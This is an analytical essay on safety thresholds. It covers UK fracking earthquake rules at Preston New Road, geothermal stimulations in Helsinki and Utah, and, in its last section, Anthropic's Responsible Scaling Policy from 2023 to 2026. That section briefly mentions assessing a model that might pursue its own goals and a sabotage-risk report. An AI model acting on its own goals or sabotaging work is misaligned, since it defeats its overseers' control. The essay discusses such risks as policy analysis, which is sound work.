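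All nine occurred after pumping had stopped, so the red light at this well never interrupted it and only delayed the next stage.

Published accounts differ on how long after the last injection the magnitude 2.9 earthquake came. Kettlety and colleagues give over 60 hours in one place and within 72 hours in another, while Schultz and colleagues, in their 2023 study of British red lights, give more than 72. The best evidence is in a report for the regulator, *Geomechanical Interpretation of Induced Seismicity at the Preston New Road PNR-2 Well* (Verdon, Kettlety and Kendall, 2020). It lists one earthquake 14 hours after the end of stage 7, at 05:01 on 24 August, and another 33 hours after it, at 23:01 that day. Stage 7 therefore ended between 14:00 and 15:00 on 23 August, about 66 hours before the largest earthquake.

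According to the text of Cuadrilla's report and the daily logs described in DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla fracked seven times before record-breaking tremor* (2019), pumping continued until 23 August. One table in the report dates stage 7 to 22 August, which may be where the longer figure comes from. If that date were right, Cuadrilla would have broken the 18-hour rule, because the three earthquakes after stage 6 ruled out pumping at any time on 22 August. The wait after the third earthquake ended at 10:23 on 23 August, about four hours before stage 7 finished.

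Besides waiting, Cuadrilla cut the fluid volume for stage 7 from about 400 cubic metres to between 142 and 190 (sources differ) and thickened the fluid so that it would not travel as far. No earthquake above magnitude 0 occurred during pumping, but the largest one came after pumping stopped.

The locations of the small earthquakes show why the fault responded only after each stage had ended. For reasons that remain unclear, a second zone of fractures opened from stage 4 onwards, about 100 metres east of the section that Cuadrilla was pumping. It grew southwards until it met the fault, which nobody had mapped and which is hard to make out in the survey data even now that geologists know where it is. Pressure took several hours to travel along this route.

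The first well was a poor guide to the fault near the second. At the first well, about ten stages put 1,600 cubic metres of fluid into a fault that crossed the well, and the largest earthquake was about magnitude 1.5. At the second well, at most three stages put about 1,000 cubic metres into a shorter fault some 250 metres away. Kettlety and colleagues attribute the larger earthquake there to the second fault's direction. The first fault needed more than 10 megapascals of extra pressure to slip, while the second probably needed almost none.

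The forecasting method also fell short. When Kettlety and colleagues treated stage 7 as a separate injection, the method's two versions gave maximum magnitudes of about 1.3 and 2.0. When they combined stage 7 with the earlier stages, one version gave only about 2.5. The other gave about 3.5, but it had given the same figure before there was any sign of the fault, so the figure did not reflect the fault's appearance. The b-value was at least 1.5 in the new fractures and about 1 on the fault. Most of the recorded earthquakes came from the fractures, so they dominated the forecast and made a large earthquake look less likely than it was.

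The magnitude 2.9 earthquake struck three days after pumping, when the rules no longer required Cuadrilla to run its underground instruments around the clock. Those instruments were not recording at the time, but instruments at the surface did record the earthquake.

### The moratorium

The regulator suspended fracturing within hours. By then Cuadrilla had pumped seven of about 45 planned stages, and it started removing its equipment on 30 September. On 2 November 2019 the government announced a moratorium, under which it would presume against any new consent for fracturing. The Oil and Gas Authority's *Summary report of the scientific analysis of the data* gives the reasons as the disturbance to people living near the site and the regulator's finding that nobody could accurately predict the probability or size of these earthquakes. The same report concluded that attempts to reduce the earthquakes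 had only limited success.

Cuadrilla argued in December 2020 that the government should review its decision in light of the regulator's studies. The government reconsidered in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fears about energy supply, but the moratorium was in force when Schultz and colleagues published their study in October 2023. Labour won the July 2024 general election on a manifesto that promised to ban fracking permanently.

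### A red light that worked as an amber one

Schultz and colleagues define a red light as the last point at which an operator can stop before the risk exceeds what people will tolerate. Crossing it ends the operation. They classify the British rule as an amber light with compulsory precautions, because it allowed an operator to resume after 18 hours.

They calculated the magnitude at which a red light, as they define it, should be set, using the method they had applied in Texas. It has three measures of risk: how many households feel the shaking, how many suffer damage, and the chance that a collapsing building kills a person living nearby. For each possible site, they ran 3,000 simulations of what could follow a red light and took the lowest magnitude at which the median outcome reached the limit for any of the three measures.

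The resulting threshold was about 1.7 for both Preese Hall and Preston New Road. Across the country, thresholds ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 and averaged about 1.8. They were lowest around cities such as Manchester and Liverpool, at about 1.3. They reached 2.3 on the Yorkshire coast between Bridlington and Scarborough, where fewer people would feel an earthquake.

The proposal as a whole is not more lenient than the British system, even though its red light of 1.7 is well above the British 0.5. Schultz and colleagues suggest setting the amber light two units below the red, which at these sites would be −0.3, so an operator would have to take precautions earlier. The operator would also have to leave for good at a magnitude that led to a pause under the old rule.

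### Would an adaptive threshold have stopped the second well?

Schultz and colleagues checked what their red light would have done in August 2019. A fixed threshold of magnitude 1.7 would have failed. The largest earthquake before stage 7, on 21 August, was magnitude 1.55, just too small to trigger it. The magnitude 2.1 earthquake on 24 August would have triggered it, but by then the pumps had been off for 33 hours and there was no injection left to cancel.

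An adaptive threshold might have done better, because there was a different kind of warning sign at the second well. The stimulation share R_S, the fraction of earthquakes that occur before injection stops, is typically about 86% in other sequences. At this well it was between 58% and 78% in the first four stages, then fell to 37% in stage 5 and 25% in stage 6. A growing share of the earthquakes was occurring after injection stopped, which made a larger trailing event more likely.

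The formula for the largest earthquake of a whole sequence shows how much the red light should fall in response. With Schultz and colleagues' b-value of about 1.05, the median rise above the red light, (1/b) log₁₀(1/R_S), is 0.06 units when R_S is 86%, 0.41 when it is 37% and 0.57 when it is 25%. To keep the risk constant, the red light has to come down by the increase from 0.06, which is about 0.35 local magnitude units after stage 5 and 0.5 after stage 6. On the moment scale, where changes in small earthquakes at this site are about two-thirds as large, the reductions are roughly 0.2 and 0.3. Schultz and colleagues, who ran a million random draws for each value, report about 0.2 and 0.4.

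The first reduction would have put the red light for stage 6 at a local magnitude of about 1.4. The magnitude 1.55 earthquake that evening would have crossed it and ended the operation, two days before stage 7 and almost five days before the magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The 25% share could not have affected that decision, because it depends on the trailing events of stage 6. It would have lowered the threshold only for stage 7, which Cuadrilla would not have pumped.

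The same procedure would not have ended the operation at the first well. Schultz and colleagues count this as a success too, because that well caused no earthquake they class as intolerable. They could not test the procedure on Preese Hall because there were too few recordings.

They warn that their analysis has the benefit of hindsight. In practice, nobody knows well how neighbouring stages connect to the same fault, or whether a share measured in one stage is a good guide to the share in the next. They call their updating rule simplistic and present the second well as a case for developing a better one.

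The result should also be read with caution because the fixed threshold missed by only 0.15 units. Magnitude estimates usually disagree by at least that much, so a small error could have changed the result. The test was also not independent. Schultz and colleagues had set the red light partly from the public's reaction to the magnitude 1.6 and 2.9 earthquakes at this same well, which partly explains why the threshold falls between the two. The test does provide evidence that R_S was dropping before the large earthquake and that an operator could have seen this at the time.

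Stopping on 21 August might not have prevented the largest earthquake either. By Cuadrilla's figures, the company injected 833 cubic metres of fluid in stages 5 and 6 and another 142 in stage 7. If those three stages supplied the fluid that reached the fault, about 85% of it was already underground when the adaptive red light would have come on.

### Too strict, or too weak?

The industry thought the limit was needlessly strict and had asked for a review, according to DrillOrDrop's *Cuadrilla's fracking data released* (2019). Clarke and colleagues called it by some margin the most stringent limit on ground motion they knew of in any industry. NSTA acknowledged that it was the lowest for fracturing. After the magnitude 1.55 earthquake, Cuadrilla compared the shaking to dropping a large bag of shopping on the floor and said that movements of this size were far below anything harmful (Power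 Technology's *Cuadrilla pauses fracking at Lancashire site after earth tremor*).

That was true of the earthquake itself, but a red light also has to account for earthquakes that may follow. Within five days, the same fault produced one with roughly 20 to 30 times the seismic moment.

The opposite complaint is that the limit failed to protect residents. The British Geological Survey received 2,266 reports about the magnitude 2.9 earthquake. Residents reported hairline cracks in 97 homes and more visible cracks in 50, although no expert checked these. Schultz and colleagues' model estimates about 61 homes with hairline cracks and almost none with worse damage, and a model commissioned by the regulator estimates 52. Both imply that slight damage begins well below the magnitude 3.5 that Clarke and colleagues had assumed. The regulator's summary suggests keeping earthquakes below about 2.5.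 Measured from 2.5, the British safety margin was two magnitude units, which is at the bottom of the range that Verdon and Bommer recommend and looks much less excessive.

Both complaints have some merit, because the rule had a very low threshold and a very weak consequence. By the Gutenberg-Richter relation with a b-value of 1.05, about one in 330 earthquakes above magnitude 0.5 should reach 2.9. If the operator had stopped permanently at the first red light, few further earthquakes would have followed and the risk would have been small. But it was allowed to continue, and the two wells produced 17 earthquakes above 0.5, by Clarke and colleagues' count for the first and Cuadrilla's for the second. The chance that at least one of them would reach 2.9 was about 5%, and the low b-value on the second fault would have raised it.

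Lowering the red light to 0.0 would have caused more pauses, but the operator could still have restarted after each one. Making 0.5 a permanent stop would have protected residents, but it would have ended work at the first well by 29 October 2018 at the latest, when DrillOrDrop (2019) records a magnitude 1.1 earthquake, two weeks after pumping began. The industry could reasonably have objected, since nothing at the first well harmed anyone. The argument for a higher threshold that permanently ends the work is that it allows harmless earthquakes but not unlimited restarts.

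The 18-hour pause was also shorter than the delays it was meant to cover. The magnitude 2.1 and 2.9 earthquakes came 33 and 66 hours after pumping, so an operator could start a new stage before the previous one had shown its full effect. A longer wait after stage 6 might have changed little, because no earthquake of magnitude 0.5 or more occurred between the afternoon of 22 August and the start of stage 7. But Cuadrilla restarted knowing that the last three red-light events had all come after pumping, and the criterion for resuming did not require it to explain why.

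### Public reaction as a measure of tolerable risk

Any red light of the kind that Schultz and colleagues propose needs a figure for how much disturbance is too much. In Texas they had simply chosen one. For Britain they tried to infer it from how the public and politicians had reacted to earlier earthquakes:

| Earthquake | Local magnitude | Classed as |
|---|---|---|
| Horse Hill, Surrey, February 2019 | 3.2 | Intolerable |
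| Preston New Road, second well, 26 August 2019 | 2.9 | Intolerable |
| Preese Hall, April 2011 | 2.3 | Intolerable |
| Preston New Road, second well, 24 August 2019 | 2.1 | Aggravating |
| Preston New Road, second well, 21 August 2019 | 1.6 | Tolerable |
| Preston New Road, first well, December 2018 | 1.6 | Tolerable |

They modelled how many households the magnitude 1.6 and 2.9 earthquakes at the second well had affected, and set the limit between the two counts. The limit was 9,571 households that just feel the shaking, 5,478 that find it "exciting", or 2,719 that find it somewhat frightening. For damage, it was an expected 0.1 households with hairline cracks, which is effectively none.

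The approach makes the value judgment visible and puts thresholds from different places on a common scale. By this measure, British tolerance was closest to what Alberta's rules imply, although Alberta's red lights are at magnitudes 3.0 and 4.0. Much of the difference in magnitude reflects how many people live near the wells. This weakens the industry's argument that Britain must have been too strict because its red light was so much lower than Canada's.

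But the reaction to an earthquake depends on more than how many people feel it. For several decades the British public put up with earthquakes of up to magnitude 3.1 from mining, some in the same areas as the shale. Population growth of 10 to 20% since 1980 cannot explain why tolerance has fallen. The Horse Hill earthquakes were probably natural, but they caused public concern because people suspected nearby oil drilling. Schultz and colleagues cite surveys in which British people were less willing to accept earthquakes from fracturing than from any other way of extracting resources. They see no contradiction, because tolerance legitimately depends on whether people know a risk and have consented to it. A critic could answer that a limit derived this way partly measures opposition to shale gas, so the same shaking would be acceptable from a geothermal well but not from a gas well.

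The classifications are also debatable. Schultz and colleagues call the magnitude 2.1 earthquake aggravating but not intolerable, partly because the authorities allowed operations to continue. But Cuadrilla pumped nothing between that earthquake and the magnitude 2.9 some 33 hours later, so nobody found out whether the public or the regulator would have accepted a restart. People who had already felt several earthquakes that week may also have been angrier about the last one than if it had happened on its own. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed limits don't account for this.

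With so few cases, the method can only give a range for the limit, and the estimates within that range are rough. In the model, an average of 6,249 households felt the magnitude 2.9 earthquake, which is oddly below the 9,571 that Schultz and colleagues treat as tolerable.

The choice of what to count matters more than any of these errors. Around Blackpool, the red light would be at about magnitude 1.7 if it were set to limit nuisance, about 1.8 to limit damage, and about 3.5 to limit only the risk of death. The threshold therefore shifts by nearly two units depending on whether regulators count annoyance and cracked plaster. Schultz and colleagues say their estimates would improve if policymakers stated how much risk is acceptable. Doing so before drilling began would also spare residents from having to show the limit through their anger after an earthquake.

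## Helsinki and Utah: stimulations that stayed small

In the summer of 2018 a Finnish company pumped about 18,200 cubic metres of water into hot rock on the edge of Helsinki, more than one and a half times as much as the operator at Basel had injected. The largest earthquake had a moment magnitude of 1.9. A research project in Utah injected a similar volume in 2022 and 2024, and its largest earthquake had a magnitude of 1.8. Zhou and colleagues list both among the geothermal projects that managed earthquake risk adequately. Other operators can copy this success only if the earthquakes stayed small because of careful pumping rather than the local rock.

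### The Helsinki rule

St1 Deep Heat drilled a well 6.1 kilometres deep in Espoo, just west of Helsinki, to supply heat to the local district heating network. The city's buildings department would not let the company inject water without an approved traffic-light system, but Finland has so few earthquakes that there was little data to base one on.

Ader, Chendorain and colleagues (2019), in *Setting up traffic light system thresholds for geothermal stimulation in Helsinki, Finland*, explain how they chose the limits. Like the Berlín team, they started from ground velocity. Amber was 1 mm/s, half the level they took as the threshold of human perception. Red was 7.5 mm/s, half the level at which cosmetic damage might begin. They then had to translate these velocities into magnitudes. The Berlín team had used the median prediction, which real shaking exceeds half the time. The Helsinki team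 instead calculated the probability that an earthquake of a given magnitude would exceed the limit directly above it:

P = 1 − Φ((ln v − ln v̂) / σ)

Here v is the velocity limit, v̂ is the median velocity predicted for that magnitude, σ is the scatter around the prediction, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. An earthquake of local magnitude 2.1 had a 2% chance of exceeding 7.5 mm/s, so 2.1 became the red light. If the team and the regulator had accepted a 10% chance, the red light would have been about 2.7.

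Either of two conditions set off the amber light:

- A surface instrument measured at least 1 mm/s, and the network detected an earthquake of magnitude 1.0 or more near the well.
- The network detected an earthquake of magnitude 1.2 or more, whatever the surface instruments measured.

The first condition prevented false alarms. Blasting and traffic also shake a city, and an earthquake below magnitude 1.0 had less than a 2% chance of causing that much shaking, so the shaking probably had another source. The second condition covered shaking that the 14 surface instruments missed because it happened between them. The team calculated a threshold of magnitude 1.6, at which an earthquake had a 10% chance of exceeding 1 mm/s. The regulator thought that was too high and had it lowered to 1.2, which Ader and colleagues considered too cautious. Of the 36 amber alerts that followed, only six involved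 shaking of 1 mm/s or more. But an amber alert required little more from the company than some phone calls and a report, so the extra alerts did not delay the work much.

At a red light, the company had to stop immediately and could restart only with the local authorities' approval. Any earthquake within five kilometres of the injection point counted, whether or not it was natural. The company therefore could not avoid an alert by disputing the cause, as prosecutors say the developer did at Pohang.

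Measured shaking was about three times the median prediction of one equation used to set the thresholds and ten times that of the other. The thresholds still worked because the team had allowed for so much scatter. The strongest shaking recorded was 3.0 mm/s, well below the red limit.

### Changing the pumping as the data came in

The operator adjusted the pumping in response to earthquakes without waiting for the traffic light to change. Kwiatek and colleagues, who monitored the earthquakes, describe the procedure in *Controlling Fluid-Induced Seismicity During a 6.1-km-deep Geothermal Stimulation in Finland*. They had 24 seismometers in boreholes, half of them in an observation well about ten metres from the injection well, according to *Controlling Induced Seismicity During Hydraulic Stimulation* (2019). In near-real time, the team tracked how often earthquakes occurred, where, how large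 they were, and how much energy they released as pumping added energy. The operator then stopped pumping, or varied the flow rate between 400 and 800 litres a minute and the wellhead pressure between 60 and 90 megapascals. The top flow rate was about a quarter of Basel's, but the top pressure was three times as high.

The number of earthquakes rose quickly when the operator held the flow near 800 litres a minute for a couple of hours, and it fell during pauses in pumping. No earthquake reached the red-light threshold in 49 days, but the largest, at local magnitude 1.9, came within 0.2 units of it. Three of the amber alerts came after injection had ended, the last about 30 hours later.

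Kwiatek and colleagues conclude that this procedure prevented an earthquake large enough to stop the project. They had helped run it, and there was no comparison well pumped without it.

### Control or favourable geology?

The Helsinki earthquakes were smaller than their number would suggest. The stimulation caused 1,357 earthquakes of local magnitude 0 or more, with a b-value of 1.32. By the Gutenberg-Richter relation, about 2.3 of them should have reached magnitude 2.1, the red-light threshold, so the chance of at least one red light was about 90%.

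This calculation uses the actual number of earthquakes, so it already accounts for the smaller maximum usually expected when gentler pumping causes fewer of them. None reached 2.1 either because the pumping changed the mix of sizes or because the water never reached a fault big enough for a larger earthquake. The shortfall appeared only in the fifth and shallowest stage, perhaps because the rock there was different or because the operator had become better at controlling the earthquakes after several weeks of practice.

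*Numerical investigation of the effect of fluid pressurization rate* describes a wider debate over whether operators can limit the largest earthquake through volume, pressure and flow rate, or whether the stress in the rock and the local geology mostly determine it. Dempsey (2025), summarising a study of a geothermal site where operations varied, writes that the observations suggest operators can control seismicity through injection rate and pressure. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cycled fluid injection limits maximum earthquake size*, found that alternating injection with extraction suppressed delayed earthquakes, but that the fault's structure, the stress on it and the injected volume determined the maximum earthquake size.

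Earthquake magnitudes can have a natural limit. Verdon and Schultz (2026), in *Induced earthquakes in the southern Delaware Basin, Texas*, found that magnitudes there are cut off at about 4.0, probably because the faults are confined to certain rock layers and are too narrow to produce anything larger.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change either the pumping or the rock while keeping the other the same. A second stimulation at the Helsinki site kept both much the same. The operator injected 2,875 cubic metres into a neighbouring well, at similar flow rates and pressures below 70 megapascals, and the earthquakes were again tiny. *Limited Earthquake Interaction During a Geothermal Hydraulic Stimulation in Helsinki, Finland* estimates that the fractures that slipped were 1 to 30 metres across. This shows that the first result was not a fluke, but the second would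 be expected under either explanation.

*Enhancing Induced Seismicity* (Mueller, 2026) describes small field experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to cause a larger earthquake. Injections without "pre-conditioning", a preparatory treatment of the site, produced more small earthquakes but no main one. Operators can therefore affect the size of earthquakes as well as their number, at least at the scale of an experiment.

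Evidence that geology matters comes from sites where the rock differed but the method was roughly the same. In a former gold mine in South Dakota, researchers injected tens of litres of water at each of three points along one borehole. Schultz and colleagues report that magnitudes stayed limited at the point where the water mainly opened new fractures, but they found no sign of a limit at the other two, where it reactivated existing fractures. At Preston New Road, Cuadrilla cut the volume of its last stage by more than half and still caused its largest earthquake. At Helsinki, whether the water could reach a large fault probably mattered more than the pumping did, though careful pumping may have kept the water from travelling as far. GFZ, the German research centre whose scientists took part in the Helsinki project, cautions that the project's figures do not transfer directly to other tectonic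 settings.

### How the tests detect a limit

An operator can't see whether a large fault is nearby, but the earthquakes may offer a clue. Schultz and colleagues test statistically for a limit on magnitude by comparing all the magnitudes in a sequence with the jumps between successive record-setting earthquakes. They call a sequence bounded if something physical limits its magnitudes and unbounded if not.

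Without a limit, the jumps follow the same distribution as the magnitudes, and a new record beats the old one by at least d units with probability 10^(−bd). If a limit lies D units above the current record, the probability becomes

P = (10^(−bd) − 10^(−bD)) / (1 − 10^(−bD))

for any d smaller than D, and zero beyond that. Suppose b is 1 and the limit is 0.3 units above the record. The chance that the next record is at least 0.2 units higher is then 26%, compared with 63% if there is no limit. As the record approaches the limit, the jumps become smaller and smaller, while most of the ordinary magnitudes look much as they did before.

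There are three tests:

1. The first measures whether the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no estimate of b. To get more jumps from the same data, the researchers shuffle the order of the earthquakes many times and repeat the comparison.
2. The second estimates the value of the limit. If the estimate is unstable, the data probably contain no limit that the test can detect.
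3. The third compares competing explanations: no limit, and limits that rise with the injected volume in different ways. It updates the odds with each new record. Odds of 3 to 1 count as substantial, 10 to 1 as strong and 100 to 1 as decisive.

One of the explanations in the third test resembles McGarr's volume limit, which failed badly at Pohang. But here the researchers fit the limit to each site's own earthquakes and test it against the possibility that there is no limit.

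### Helsinki, Utah and the two British wells

The Utah project, FORGE (the Frontier Observatory for Research in Geothermal Energy), is an experiment near Milford that aims to make this kind of geothermal power commercial. It injected about 18,500 cubic metres of fluid in ten stages. At the sixth stage, a barrier stopped the rock from fracturing and kept pressure from passing between the earlier and later stages.

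The table gives the main results. The second column compares the largest earthquake with the largest one expected from the number of earthquakes if there were no limit on their size.

| Stimulation | Largest earthquake, relative to expected | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 0.7 units smaller | Bounded | Over 100 to 1 for a limit |
| Preston New Road, first well | 0.5 smaller | Bounded | Over 100 to 1 for a limit |
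| FORGE, stages 1–6 | 0.4 to 1.3 smaller | Bounded | 99 to 100% confidence in first test |
| FORGE, stages 7–10 | 0.1 larger | Unbounded | About 50 to 1 against a limit |
| Preston New Road, second well, western group | 1.2 smaller | Bounded | Over 99.99% confidence in first test |
| Preston New Road, second well, eastern group | 0.8 larger | Unbounded | About 100 to 1 against a limit |

Schultz and colleagues attribute the change at FORGE and at the second British well to a larger fault. The fault at the British well went on to produce a magnitude 2.9 earthquake, while nothing at FORGE exceeded 1.8. An unbounded result therefore removes a reason for the operator to expect only small earthquakes, but it doesn't predict a large one.

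A fixed red light would have led to the same decision at Helsinki and FORGE, because their volumes and largest earthquakes were almost the same. But the tests suggest that the last four stages at FORGE carried more risk than anything at Helsinki.

### What the tests add to a red light

The usual safety margin allows for a big jump in magnitude in any sequence. Schultz and colleagues calculated what an operator might gain by knowing whether its sequence was bounded or unbounded. If the largest earthquake so far is 0.3 magnitude units below the red-light threshold, the next record-breaking earthquake would cross it in about 30% of unbounded cases and 4% of bounded ones. The largest jump was 1.2 units in their unbounded sequences and about 0.3 in their bounded ones.

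They suggest that an operator could continue as planned after a bounded stage, and treat an unbounded one with caution or abandon it. They also suggest that operators could inject closer to the red light in bounded stages to open more fractures, though they say this needs further research. This second use is riskier because, at 0.1 units below the red light, about half of the next records would cross it even in bounded sequences. A bounded result also applies only to the rock the water has reached so far.

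The tests also need enough earthquakes. In real sequences, the third test needed between 30 and 200, and usually 50 to 100, to identify a limit with confidence. At the first British well, about 100 earthquakes made a limit 24 times as likely as no limit. A limit is usually detectable only if it is at least half a magnitude unit below the largest earthquake otherwise expected. With too few earthquakes, a bounded sequence can look unbounded, as Schultz and colleagues acknowledge in their laboratory study. This error is fairly safe, since it makes the operator more careful than necessary. The first test can also make the opposite error, detecting a limit that isn't there, if the b-value changes during injection.

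Hindsight also helped the researchers divide the earthquakes into groups that shared connected fractures, which they did to find the switch at FORGE and the second British well. An operator would have to do this during the stimulation, before knowing which group mattered. If the operator grouped the first earthquakes on a new fault with hundreds from ordinary fractures, the combined data might still look bounded.

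All these results come from past data. In 2025 Schultz and colleagues proposed that operators could soon run the tests between stages. Schultz's abstract for an April 2026 talk covers the same past cases and mentions no live use. The following month, the exploration geophysicists' society had a talk by Schultz on bounded growth in its programme for an industry workshop (SEG, 2026), so operators are at least hearing about the method.

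## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Schultz and colleagues designed their tests to show an operator how far it can trust its warning signs. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had a similar problem in 2023, when it promised to pause if its models became dangerous faster than it could protect them. Because it had no record of past accidents, it had to choose a safety margin rather than calculate one.

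Anthropic (2023) made its promise to pause in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. The company loosened the testing rules in 2024, applied stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025 and dropped the general promise to pause in February 2026.

### The 2023 promise

The policy covered disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which were loosely based on US rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

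| Level | What the model can do | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing dangerous, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Basic security, training to refuse harmful requests, tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows a low-level ability to act on its own | Security against thieves other than states, and experts must try and fail to misuse the model |
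| ASL-4 | To be defined before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model | To be defined |

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would count as ASL-3 if it showed these dangerous abilities, or if further work costing less than 1% as much as its training could bring them out.

There were two kinds of safeguards. Containment measures protected the model's weights from theft, and Anthropic had to have them in place before training went past the threshold. Deployment measures limited what users could do with the model, and Anthropic needed them before anyone used it, including its own staff. The company would pause training if the containment measures weren't ready, and delay the release if only the deployment measures weren't.

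Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computation needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. The company also aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. Its effective compute may grow fourfold by the next test, but the sixfold buffer still leaves it below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. That margin left room for training to continue while the testers worked. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute at the frontier grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, a sixfold buffer covers about six months of progress.

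If a test triggered before the containment measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. What happened next depended on the findings:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
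- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

Resumption therefore depended mainly on safeguards, whereas Britain's rule for fracturing relied on an 18-hour wait. But the first outcome let the company decide that its own alarm had been false.

The policy allowed one exception. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions after consulting governments. However, it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make a dangerous model of its own acceptable. The stated purpose was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

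### Looser testing rules

Anthropic replaced the policy on 15 October 2024. It reported in its public log of updates where it had fallen short of the first version. Its most recent tests had been three days late. Some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its methods. The company could therefore follow the fourfold interval and check that it had done so, but it had not shown that it could meet its aim of a sixfold buffer.

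Version 2.0 kept the fourfold interval, extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of improving the tests.

The longer interval allowed models to improve more between tests. Developers can improve a finished model with better prompting, tools and fine-tuning, and Anthropic informally estimates that this is equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. At that rate, effective compute grows by a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. If a model also came just short of the fourfold trigger, its total gain between tests could have reached about 5.3 times on the old three-month schedule, which is within a sixfold buffer, and 6.9 times on the new six-month schedule, which exceeds it.

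The new version was stricter in another respect. Under the first policy, a model stayed at its current level unless a test triggered a change. Now Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if it could not make that case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The Helsinki traffic-light system handled uncertainty similarly, counting any earthquake near the well whether or not the pumping had caused it.

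Version 2.2 also set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic could first use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as sending questions on a dangerous subject to a weaker model. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. Meanwhile, it would pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the stronger measures only rarely.

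By then, Anthropic had widened its exception for competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace this change to the policy's second version. Under that version, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. It had rejected almost exactly this reasoning in the 2023 footnote.

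Anthropic made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1 dropped the promise to define each level before training models at the level below. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had or could request access to the systems that handle the weights.

### Claude Opus 4 and the unclear signal

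Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. It was unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To assess this, Anthropic compared what people with basic technical training, funding and up to a year to work could achieve with the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023.

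In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new safeguards. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that in internal tests the model had been better than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This does not establish that a novice could make such a weapon with the model's advice.

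Anthropic described the decision as a cautious step that its policy permitted. But version 2.2 of the policy arguably required the decision, because the company could not clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

The decision can be expressed as a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile if

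pL > C, or p > C/L

When the possible harm is very large and the safeguards impose a fairly small burden, even a small p is enough to justify them. The safeguards for Opus 4 were burdensome but bearable. Smaller AI systems called classifiers screened questions and answers for help with weapons. They used a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the file of model weights is very large, this limit would make stealing it slower and easier to notice.

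A pause costs a company far more than classifiers do, so the same formula requires a much higher p before a pause is worthwhile. A rule that treats doubt as a crossing is therefore easy to keep when crossing means adding safeguards, but hard when it means stopping. Opus 4 tested only the easier case. The release went ahead with safeguards that were ready because, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains, the company had started work on them before any model needed them.

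Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still had no clear answer for its models, a situation Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity" in its explanation of version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long trial in a physical laboratory, which Anthropic supported, also gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

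Anthropic handled a second unclear signal differently. Another threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, and two weeks later it removed the threshold.

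### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that statement and the general promise to pause that it implied.

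Anthropic also stopped specifying levels of safeguards for models more than one step ahead. It turned protecting model weights from theft by well-resourced states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which the earlier policy had assessed without setting a threshold. But it promised to maintain or strengthen the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its competitors did.

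Three commitments in an appendix depend on competitors, and the first two can still require a delay:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
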